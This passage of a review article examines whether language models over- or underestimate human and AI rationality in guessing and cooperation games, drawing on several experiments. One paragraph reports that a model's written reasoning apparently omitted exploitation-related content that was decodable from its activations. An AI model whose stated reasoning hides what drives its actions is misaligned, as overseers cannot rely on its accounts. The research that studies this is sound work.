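| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

The models in the table show no general tendency to overestimate people's rationality. Of their 20 average guesses, 18 are below the human average, but only 11 are below the best reply. All five models guessed too low against Nagel's students with p = 2/3, while four of the five guessed too high against the first-year students.

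The models differ more from one another than the paper's conclusion suggests. Llama 4 most clearly overestimated people's rationality. Its guess of 2.8 would be right only if students averaged about 4, and it missed the best reply by 12 points on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed too high in three of the four versions, which implies that they underestimated people's rationality. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, missing by about 3 points on average, and three of its four guesses could easily have won. HSE University's summary that the models guess close to 0 against conference audiences fits only Llama 4.

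The models' written explanations, which Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort by type of reasoning, show a similar split. Of Llama 4's 800 explanations, 487 either cited the equilibrium directly or continued the reasoning all the way to 0, compared with 54 of GPT-4o's and 16 of Claude Sonnet 4's.

### Signs that the forecasts are crude

GPT-4o's guesses against Nagel's students hardly changed with the target fraction. It guessed 20.4 when the target was half the average and 22.0 when it was two thirds. If both guesses were best replies, it must have expected the students to average 42 in the first game and 34 in the second. Students would be more likely to guess lower in the first game, since a smaller fraction makes lower guesses sensible, and Nagel's students did guess lower. GPT-4o may have been biased toward 22, the familiar answer from the two-thirds game. If so, its overly high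 guess in the first game is weak evidence that it underestimates people's rationality.

The models also misjudged which students would guess lower. When the fraction was the same, all five guessed higher against the first-year students than against Nagel's students, although the first-year students had chosen lower numbers. The description of the first-year students is a likely reason. The version that Alekseenko and colleagues print for the two-player game adds that these students had no formal training in game theory, and the models seem to have expected less from them because of it.

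Gemini and Llama 4 exaggerated the difference between students and experts. The best reply was 6.8 points lower against the conference audiences than against the first-year students, but Gemini's guess was 15.9 points lower and Llama 4's was 15.2 points lower. GPT-4o mini's guess was only 2.2 points lower. The wording may have contributed here too, because the paper describes the audiences as attending decision-making conferences in one place and game theory conferences in another.

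Some of the lowest guesses came in versions for which the paper gives no human average. Gemini guessed 0.4 with p = 2/3 against people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. It guessed 24.9 against people with low scores. In a three-player game with p = 0.7, it guessed 0.04 against people described as neither angry nor sad. Conference audiences averaged 19, so an average near 0 is implausible for either the high scorers or the calm people. Gemini almost certainly overestimated both groups' rationality, though it guessed too high against first-year students.

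Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models ranging in size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The largest guessed closest to 0, which they interpret as greater sophistication, but lowering a guess makes it more accurate only until it reaches the best reply. The largest model's guesses were closer to the best reply than the next largest model's in all four versions in the table. It still guessed both too high (20.8 when the best reply was 13.1) and too low (17.7 when the best reply was 24.0).

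### Role play and wording

The prompt in these experiments told the model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and that "you possess the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." Alekseenko and colleagues wanted the model to stand in for one of the original participants, but the prompt also described a game to win.

Imitating people and trying to beat them call for different guesses. A model that imitates a student in Nagel's two-thirds sessions should guess about 37 on average, while one that tries to beat those students should guess about 24. GPT-4o's guess of 22 is close to the second number but far from the first. The instruction could also push guesses in either direction. A model playing a novice might reason less deeply than it could, but a model that treats the others as its equals might conclude that they will all choose the same number, which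 leads to 0. The guesses therefore depend on both what the model believes about people and how it interprets its role.

Changing the wording also changed the results. The researchers replaced words with synonyms in one check, and in another they turned the game into a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. GPT-4o mini's guess against Nagel's students with p = 2/3 was 22.2 with the original wording, 33.5 with synonyms and 29.0 in the television version. The best reply is 24.0, so the model guessed slightly too low with the original wording and well above the best reply with the other two. GPT-4o's guess against conference audiences fell from 20.5 to 7.6 in the television version, from above the best reply of 12.4 to below it.

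Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that their main results hold under these changes, and most of the comparisons between groups of opponents do. Whether a particular model overestimates or underestimates people's rationality is less stable. Both alternative prompts also included the statement that the players were equally able, so neither shows what the models would have guessed without it.

### Ranking people and placing them

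Kim describes models as holding a prior of "human inferiority", meaning that they expect people to be less rational than AIs. Liu and colleagues find that models overestimate how rational people are. Both claims can be true, because a model can rate people below AIs and still rate them too highly.

GPT-4o predicted less rational choices from monkeys than from people. Even so, the choices it predicted for monkeys had a 0.87 correlation with expected value, far above the 0.48 for people's actual choices.

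In the guessing game, too, a model that guesses 20 against people and 0 against AIs ranks people below AIs, but whether it overestimates people depends on which people it faces. With 18 players, a guess of 20 implies an expected average of 30.6. That is too low for the students in Nagel's two-thirds game, so the model would overestimate them. It is about right for the first-year students and too high for the conference audiences, whom the model would underestimate. Kim's prompt specified only "humans", so the experiment has no single correct forecast.

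A model that overestimates people's rationality also treats people and AIs more alike than it should, provided that its forecast of AIs is correct. Suppose it guesses 20 against people and 0 against AIs, then learns the people average 36.73. Its best guess against people rises to 24, which widens the gap between its two guesses from 20 points to 24. Overestimating human rationality therefore cannot explain why models guess lower against AIs, because correcting the mistake would widen the gap. If the gap is too large, the model must either underestimate people's rationality or overestimate that of AIs.

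### Where the belief might come from

Liu and colleagues suggest that training text leads models to overestimate how rational people are. Blog posts, news articles and books are edited to remove mistakes and bad arguments, so they contain more polished reasoning than people produce in everyday life. Developers often later train models on human ratings of their answers, which may add to the effect because raters may reward what they expect from a reasonable person over what people really do. Both suggestions are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test either.

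Models may instead predict people's choices by solving the problem themselves, an explanation that fits the data at least as well. In one version of the gambling task, models had to say which gamble "you" would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its own choices correlated with expected value at 0.93, and its predictions of people's choices at 0.94. GPT-4-Turbo's figures were 0.91 and 0.93. The models apparently worked out the better gamble in both cases and gave it as the answer. This would also explain why they overestimate people's rationality only when they have room to calculate.

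If models expect people to choose as they do, models that calculate better could be worse at predicting people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who maximizes expected payoff. Conversational models stayed below 0.5. People were at 0.14, partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. By comparing related versions of open models, the researchers traced the difference between the two kinds of model mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. They asked the models only for their own choices, so the results don't show whether reasoning models expect people to maximize expected payoff too.

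A model that predicts people's choices by solving the problem itself would not always overestimate their rationality. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews comparisons between models and people in strategic games, models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In Teo's public goods game, people contributed less over the rounds, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. A player who cared only about money would contribute nothing in that game, so a model that expected people to play as it did would overestimate their generosity, not their rationality.

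### Evidence from newer models

The most recent test against real human guesses is in *BehaviorBench*, which entered 20 models in recorded sessions of the two-thirds game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17 percent of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 percent. How good these results are depends on group size, because an average player in a group of ten would win about 10 percent of the time.

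Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, won more often than GPT-5.4 and both versions of GPT-5.6, which do. This could be because long reasoning led the newer models to guess too close to 0. But win rates do not show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high, and the models may have lost for other reasons.

*BehaviorBench* also asked models to simulate how a population would play the first round of several economic games. It measured how far the simulated choices would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. Two samples of the human data would differ by about 2 points on this measure by chance. The distance was 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27 for Claude Opus 5. Leading models in 2026 thus still forecast people poorly, though these figures combine several games and do not show the direction of the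 error.

Part of the problem is that the models predict too little variation among people. Across nine tasks that included games, surveys and personality scores, the predictions of the best general-purpose models varied only 53 to 70 percent as much as people's answers. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reached 93 percent. Some of the shortfall is expected, because in most of these tasks the models predicted one person at a time. A sensible prediction for an individual stays near the average for similar people, so these predictions vary less than people's actual answers.

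A model can underestimate this variety without overestimating anyone's rationality, because the mistake is about predictability. It can hurt the model's results in the guessing game even if the model forecasts the average correctly, because fewer numbers win when the other guesses are widely spread.

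## How AIs play in fact, and how people play against them

Forecasts of other AIs, like forecasts of people, need to be checked against what those players actually choose. Kim's data allow a rough check. Each of the 28 models that guessed against "other AI models" was also one of the models the rest had to predict, so their guesses can stand in for that group's choices. Kim asked each model separately and never ran a game between them, but the published averages are enough to work out which guesses would have won.

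### The winning guess among AIs

The 28 models' mean guesses against other AI models average 8.6. Two thirds of that is about 5.8, so a model that guessed 0 would have been almost six points too low. The answer depends heavily on which models are in the group:

| Models in the group | Average guess against other AIs | Target | Spread against other AIs | Spread against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
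| All 28 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 7.2 |
| The 21 that differentiate | 4.9 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| The 12 with a median of 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the models' mean guesses, or roughly how far a typical model's mean guess is from the group's average. For the 21 models, Kim's summary gives an average of 5.39, while the appendix figures average 4.9. An average of 5.39 would put the target at 3.6.

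Three old models (gpt-3.5-turbo, claude-3-haiku and claude-3-5-haiku) raise the group's average, contributing 43 percent of the total. Without them, the average is 5.5 and the target is 3.7, still well above 0.

If all 28 models played one game with their median guesses, the target would be 5.2 and claude-3-7-sonnet would win with a guess of 5. If only the 21 played, gpt-4 would win with a guess of 1. The 12 models whose median guess is 0, including gpt-5 and o3, would lose both games to older models. By guessing 0, they overestimate how rational a mixed group of AIs is.

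Among themselves, the 12 models do much better. If a newcomer joins them and all 13 players guess 0, they all tie. But as in the earlier example with one stray guess, a newcomer who guessed 1 would win alone if one other player guessed 9 or higher and the rest guessed 0. The 12 models' mean guesses add up to about 19, so if nonzero guesses are mostly between 10 and 20, one or two models would guess above 0 in a typical game. A player who has to split the prize in a tie should then prefer 1, while 0 is fine for a player satisfied with a tie.

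Other models make the opposite mistake. Claude-sonnet-4-5 and gpt-4o apparently expected other AIs to average 13.5 and 22.5, respectively, far above the actual average even with the old models included. Of the 28 medians, 16 are below the target of 5.8 and 12 are above it, so the models have no common bias, as with their forecasts of people.

The models also disagree more about how to play against AIs than against people. Among the 21, the spread of guesses is almost twice as large against AIs, because some models drop their guess to 0 and others lower it only partway. The spread is smaller against AIs only among the 12. A player who knows only that its counterparts are AIs therefore has less reason to be confident about what they will guess than the models' descriptions of AIs as perfectly rational would suggest.

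If the label "AI models like you" means copies of the same model, 0 can be the right guess. Under that label, o1 guessed 0 every time and gpt-5 averaged 0.01, so both would have been on or very close to the target when playing their own copies. gpt-4o's guesses averaged 11.6, well above the target of 7.7 it would have faced when playing its own copies.

All these figures assume that every AI in the group knows it is playing AIs. When the 28 models thought they were playing people, their guesses averaged 20.0, which gives a target of 13.3. An AI that joined them knowing they were AIs, while they thought it was a person, should therefore guess about 13. To forecast an AI's play, one has to know what it believes about its counterparts as well as that it is an AI.

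### How alike AIs are in other games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, with 826,990 decisions in all. The models played one another, copies of themselves, and simple programs with fixed strategies. Affonso's example prompt calls the counterpart only "another player", so the results indicate how models play when they aren't told whether the counterpart is an AI or a person.

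Affonso measured agreement between models with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination, where players gain by matching their choices, and 0.11 for strategic depth, which includes guessing games. Affonso concludes that the models have converged in their competitive and coordination behavior.

Models with similar scores can still make different moves. The scores for strategic depth still ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. For the guesses of Kim's 28 models, the same coefficient is about 0.4 against people and 1.3 against other AIs. An average close to 0 inflates this coefficient, but the guesses against AIs clearly vary a good deal. Affonso's result supports the view that models are similarly capable in such games, but it is weaker evidence that one could predict a particular guess.

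Models varied widely in how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent of the time. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play only once, according to research that Affonso cites.

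The models also differed in how they ended a game of known length. A player who cares only about its own payoff should defect in the last round, because it has no future cooperation to protect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth and last. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at any point. A player who expects "rational" defection from every AI would be right about GPT-5 Nano throughout, right about Gemini 3 Pro only at the end, and mostly wrong about Claude Opus 4.6.

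Affonso finds that the developer predicts a model's cooperation better than its size or generation does. The developer is a useful predictor for Anthropic's four largest models, which all cooperated between 69 and 72 percent of the time. It is less useful for OpenAI's models, which ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, and Google's, which ranged from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Behavior also changed between versions, so experience with one version may not predict how the next will behave. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

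### Copies and mixtures

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on a wide range of questionnaires, reasoning problems and games. Almost all the models scored higher than people in games of cooperation and coordination. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because models vary less and stick to stable strategies, and they describe a "more homogeneous AI society" than human society.

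In the games where players had to anticipate one another, Zhou and colleagues had copies of a single model play together. Copies can be expected to behave alike, so their consistency is little evidence of how different models would play together. Many of the models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, were also old. Consistency did not always help, either. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the efficient solution is to take turns, and most models did not.

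The same benchmark does not generally support the belief that AIs are more rational than people. In its game theory section, only text-bison, an older Google model, scored higher than people (0.78 against 0.72), and GPT-4 scored lower. The scoring partly explains this, because it counted cooperation or generosity as irrational in four of the six games. A model could reason well and still score badly because it preferred to cooperate.

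Teo measured the spread of choices among models from one family, Qwen 2.5. It was 0.109 for copies of a single model with fixed settings and 0.179 for a mixture of models with different sizes and settings, which was close to the 0.200 for people.

Small technical differences can also change how a model plays. Teo ran one of the smaller models at different levels of compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In the two-thirds game, the model guessed about 0.9 at the strongest compression and about 44.5 at a milder one. Teo finds no such effect in larger models and treats the low guess as an artifact of the compression, so it is not evidence of deep reasoning.

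Some evidence suggests that AIs behave more uniformly than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* lists a 2025 market experiment in which models' behavior varied less than people's. It is probably safest to predict that copies of one model will behave alike and that different models will agree in some kinds of games but not in others. A player cannot tell from the label "other AI models" which of these situations it is in.

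### How people guess against language models

People who know they are playing an AI have to make the same kind of forecast. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this in April 2024 with 72 students, who played several guessing games against one another, including the two-thirds game in groups of three. The students then played the same three-player game against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, again for a prize of £3. The instructions named both chatbots and called them "advanced".

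The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average, while 38 percent guessed higher, by only 7.3 points on average. Three students chose 0 against people and eleven did against the models, which explains much of the drop in the average. Guesses above 0 averaged 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models.

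About 36 percent of the strong reasoners chose 0 against the models, compared with 10 percent of the others. Barak and Costa-Gomes identified strong reasoners by their play in the two-player game and by whether they replied correctly to known guesses and to their own predictions. The difference just misses conventional statistical significance, and the paper gives the size of the group as 12 people in one place and 17 in another. At most, the result shows that a few able students had clear ideas about how the models would play.

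The 11 students who chose 0 had to explain why. Six cited the models' ability to reason their way to 0 or their familiarity with such tasks. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, although any other number would produce the same split if everyone chose it. People can therefore expect 0 from an AI because they believe it will cooperate or pick an obvious common number, and not only because they believe it is more rational.

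The order of the games may explain part of the result, because every student played against people first and could have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the average guess drops by 4.1 points instead of 6, and the drop is no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises, from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but that increase isn't significant either. The evidence that people guess lower against AIs is suggestive, but it comes from one fairly small experiment.

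### Wrong forecasts that cost nothing

When Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both models guessed 50, so the students who expected sophisticated play from them were wrong. The best reply to two guesses of 50 is 28.6, almost exactly what the students guessed on average against people. They guessed lower against the models, which moved them away from the best reply.

The mistake was harmless, because any guess from 0 to 49 beats two guesses of 50. A student who chose 0, for example, would bring the target to 22.2, which is 22.2 points from the student's guess and 27.8 from the models'. Students therefore had no financial reason to learn that they had overestimated the models.

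Different guesses would have lost against newer models. If two models each guess 20, as many of Kim's did when they thought they were playing people, the best reply is about 11.4. The students' average guess of 23 would lose, while a guess of 0 would win. So an expectation that was wrong about the AIs of early 2024 could have been a better guide a year or two later. How accurate people's beliefs are depends on which generation of AI they face, and people may not know that.

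The students in this experiment knew they were playing AIs, but the models' prompt described their opponents only as "2 other anonymous players". The experiment therefore cannot show what happens when both sides know whom they are playing.

### Trust and cooperation with an AI

People's views about AIs can affect their play in other ways in games of trust and cooperation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 2,905 people played five two-player games. ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a participant, who still received the money, so a player who was less generous toward ChatGPT was also less generous toward a person.

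In the main comparison, players made one choice in case the other person decided and another in case ChatGPT did:

| Players' choice | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most common option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |

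In the stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly, so cooperating makes sense only if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. In the coordination game, players only need to choose the same option. The lower figure for that game means that people themselves became harder to predict when they faced ChatGPT.

Players' beliefs about ChatGPT explain some of the changes in how they play against it. They expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from people. In the coordination game, neither player gains from a mismatch, so doubts about what ChatGPT would choose are a more natural explanation than ill will. But players also reported caring less about equality when ChatGPT made the decision, which would make them less generous even if their expectations stayed the same. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two causes.

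*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people cooperated less with an AI than with a person, and felt less guilt about exploiting it, even though they expected both to be equally cooperative. This reluctance to cooperate with machines is often called the "machine penalty".

### Repeated play with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos tested whether the machine penalty persists when people can talk to the AI and play it repeatedly. They had 234 people play seven matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round there was an 80 percent chance of another, so matches lasted five rounds on average.

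Most participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2, and the rest played against another person:

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| A person | Before every round | About 77% |

A single conversation before the match raised cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos think this is because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It nearly always cooperated in the first round and rarely defected first. Its behavior was closest to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move.

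Without chat, people seem to have underestimated how cooperative GPT-5.2 would be. It cooperated in at least 98 percent of first rounds, while the participants did so in only 50 to 65 percent. By the paper's estimate, about 40 percent of the participants without chat always defected. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns less than always cooperating, so even a player who cared only about money should have cooperated. Over an average game of five rounds, someone who always cooperates earns 30 points per round, or 150 in total. Someone who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total.

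Participants seem to have learned this. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34 percent of rounds during the first three matches and in 52 percent during the last three. GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier matches and opened each one the same way, so the increase in first-round cooperation must have come from the participants.

When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with a person. The evidence for this difference is borderline, and the difference is not statistically significant in the last three matches. Participants also seem to have used different strategies. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, at an estimated 40 percent, but its estimated share against GPT-5.2 was zero. Unconditional cooperation had an estimated share of 40 percent against GPT-5.2 and 15 percent against a person. These estimates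 are uncertain because the two strategies look the same until a partner defects, and cooperation rarely broke down.

The design also limits both main comparisons. The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played at a laboratory in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the group with human partners played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos consider the student populations similar, but a difference between them could account for some of the gaps. People paired with each other had 40 seconds to chat per round, while those paired with the AI had 120. No group played against human partners without chatting, so the 49 percent figure cannot show whether there was a machine penalty for communication to remove.

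Still, this result is consistent with Dvorak and colleagues' result. People cooperated less with ChatGPT in single games where they could not talk to it, but they cooperated no less with GPT-5.2 in repeated games where they could talk to it. People may distrust AIs mainly when they have little evidence of what a particular AI will do.

### When the person knows that the counterpart is an AI

An AI that plays against people has to predict how they will act when they may know they are playing an AI. Most of the available data, however, come from people playing other people. For example, *BehaviorBench* uses guesses from players who were responding to human opponents. Some of them would probably have guessed differently if they had known that an AI was in the group.

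Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose that an AI plays the two-thirds game with two people. If they guess 29 on average, as the students did against one another, its best reply is 16.6. If they guess 23, as the students did against language models, its best reply is 13.1. An AI that correctly predicted how people play one another, and expected them to play the same way against it, would therefore guess about 3.5 points too high. The students faced two models at once, however, and people might react less to a single AI.

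Kim's prompt told models that they were "playing against humans" but not whether the humans knew they were playing an AI. The models' typical guess of 20 implies an average of about 30, which is close to what the students chose against one another and well above what they chose against models. The models may have guessed as if people were playing only other people, as in most descriptions of the game in their training data.

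In other games the correction is larger and can go in either direction. In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, an AI that relied on data from games between people would have expected 74 percent of people to trust it, but only 62 percent did. In the repeated game with chat, it would have expected too little cooperation and too much tit-for-tat. No single adjustment for people who know they face an AI would be right in all these cases, because people's reactions depend on the game and on whether they can communicate.

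Data from people playing people can still help predict how people will play against an AI when its identity is hidden. Dvorak and colleagues included a condition in which players did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. These players expected many others to delegate their decisions to ChatGPT, and about 41 percent of decisions were delegated, yet they played much as they did with people. An AI would therefore need separate forecasts depending on whether people know what it is.

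## Whether models act on what they believe

A model may expect AIs and people to play differently and still play the same way against both. For its expectations to affect its play, the model has to forecast the counterpart's move from a label or a record of past moves, work out the best response, and play it. In the two-thirds game with 18 players, the word "humans" might lead a model to forecast an average of 30.6, find that the best response is 20, and answer 20. The model can fail at any of these steps. A label can also affect its play without a forecast, for instance by prompting a stock answer. Testing whether a model acts on its belief therefore requires a measure of that belief that does not depend on how it plays.

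### Decoding a belief or asking for one

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tests the steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, open models whose internal activations researchers can inspect. In its main game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and the opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know. The prompt lists the payoffs, which are random numbers from 0 to 10, and the results of up to 30 earlier rounds. The model must answer with a single letter. The opponent is called only "Player 1", so the experiment doesn't test whether labeling it a human or an AI changes the model's play.

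The researchers measured the model's belief about the opponent in two ways. For the stated belief, they showed the model the same prompt but asked for the opponent's probabilities of choosing A and B. For the internal belief, they recorded the activations in one layer of the model just before it answered. These form a long list of numbers, h, which a simple statistical model called a probe turns into a forecast b:

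b = softmax(Wh + c)

Softmax turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers chose W and c to make the probe as accurate as possible on one set of games, where they knew the opponent's true probabilities, and then tested it on other games. They also tried a form of poker and a word game with a hidden player. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons.

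An internal belief in this sense is the best forecast that a simple probe can extract from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. The probe might be making the forecast itself, by counting past moves that the activations record. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history. The predictor did no better than chance at identifying which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did much better. But the predictor estimated the opponent's probability of choosing A almost as well as the probe did, so the decoded belief about that probability, which the paper's best-known result depends on, may be little more than a count of past moves.

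### Replying to the model's own forecast

Let u(a, a′) be the model's payoff when it plays a and the opponent plays a′. The best response to a forecast b is the action a that maximizes

Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. Suppose A pays 2 against A and 9 against B, while B pays 6 against A and 5 against B. If the model forecasts A with a probability of 70 percent, A is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 and B is worth 5.7, so B is the best response.

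The researchers calculated what the best response to the model's internal belief would have earned against the opponent's true probabilities. In about 95 percent of games, it would have earned more than the model's own play. Best responses to the model's stated beliefs also did better than its own play.

The 95 percent figure counts every gain, however small. The researchers measured a model's play as a probability for each action, so a model that chose the right action 90 percent of the time would still gain by always choosing it. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play closed 34 percent of the gap between random play and the best possible play, while best responses to its internal beliefs would have closed about 97 percent.

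Most of this large shortfall comes from Llama failing to compare the payoffs it was given, not from failing to use beliefs about the opponent. With random payoffs, one of the two actions is dominant in half of the games, where the model needs no forecast. In the paper's example prompt, B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's action, while A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A player that ignored the history and treated the opponent's two actions as equally likely would still close about 87 percent of the gap, if the opponents' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper's setup implies. Llama did far worse than that.

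One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90 percent when A was the best response to its internal belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

Beliefs had some effect on play. The researchers shifted the model's activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent strategy. In about 70 percent of trials, this moved the model's play closer to its play against opponents that really used that strategy, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Writing the decoded forecast into the prompt changed play more and weakened the preference for A, but did not reliably raise payoffs.

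The three models also had to answer without reasoning first, and all are weaker than the leading models of 2026. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4 mini, which also answered immediately. Best responses to its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed little preference for either letter. The 95 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the reasoning models in Kim's experiment.

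### Belief and action during reasoning

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed a model's belief while it reasoned. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five programs. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 percent chance of another round.

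The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions: which kind of opponent it faced, and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. By the end of its reasoning, the results were as follows:

| Opponent | Correct identification | Probability of the optimal action |
|---|---|---|
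| Always cooperates | 88% | 83% |
| Always defects | 96% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 26% | 87% |
| Grim trigger: cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 21% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 35% |

Against most opponents, the model's actions were linked to its beliefs. The model was generally more likely to choose the optimal action in rounds where it identified its opponent, and changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. Against the program that always defected, the model's belief typically settled 29 percent of the way through its reasoning, while its choice of action typically settled only at 98 percent.

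Against the random opponent, the model played well without knowing whom it faced. Defecting against random play earns an average of 3 points per round, compared with 1.5 for cooperating. Defection is also the best response to a program that always cooperates (5 points instead of 3) and to one that always defects (1 instead of 0), so a model that confuses these three opponents loses no points. Once the model has defected, grim trigger defects in every later round, so defection is then the best response to it too.

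A model loses points if it mistakes tit-for-tat for one of these programs. With a 70 percent chance of another round, cooperating throughout against tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average, while always defecting earns about 7.3. The model often defected anyway, and tit-for-tat copied it. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt looks the same as it would against a program that always defects. The model could have told the two apart by giving up 1 point to cooperate once and seeing whether the opponent cooperated in the next round.

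Reasoning did not always help. Against tit-for-tat, it cut the probability of the optimal action from 71 to 35 percent. Correct identifications of the opponent barely changed, from 49 to 51 percent, so the average accuracy of the model's beliefs cannot explain the drop. In 95 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had earlier reached the correct identification and then abandoned it.

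The model's written reasoning was also incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a second method to decode words from the model's activations. In about 74 percent of rounds, words related to exploitation appeared among the decoded words but never in the text. The reasoning that Kim published could therefore omit some of what influenced the guesses. However, these results all come from one fairly small model, and the multiple-choice question may itself have suggested categories that the model was not using.

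### When the prompt states the opponent's depth

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* examines separately how models form beliefs from information and how they act on those beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B played four games against opponents at levels 0 to 9, and in each game every level corresponds to a different move. In one game, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points. They earn 24 more if their number is exactly 2 below the opponent's, or 8 more if it is exactly 1 below. A level 0 player chooses 70, a level 1 player replies with 68, a level 2 player with 66, and so on. The correct reply to a level 5 opponent, who chooses 60, is 58.

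The table shows the range of scores across the four models, first with the depth stated and then with only 30 past moves to go on. An answer counts as correct only if it was exactly one level above the opponent:

| Game | Depth stated | Depth inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Number game (50 to 70) | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring version | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
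| Nash demand game | 49–88% | under 3% |

When the prompt stated the opponent's depth, three of the models usually replied correctly. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game, but 91 to 100 percent of its answers were within one level of the right one. It typically predicted the move of an opponent one level below the stated depth and replied correctly to that prediction, so it acted on its belief even though the belief was wrong.

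Sonnet's errors begin when the prompt stops describing how the opponent thinks and names its level instead. The errors may therefore come from this change in wording rather than from the extra steps.

All four models' actions matched the beliefs they wrote down at almost every level, unlike Llama's. These models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, which probably helped. The comparison leaves out answers in which the belief or the action didn't match a single level, so the true agreement is probably somewhat lower.

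### When the model must infer it from past moves

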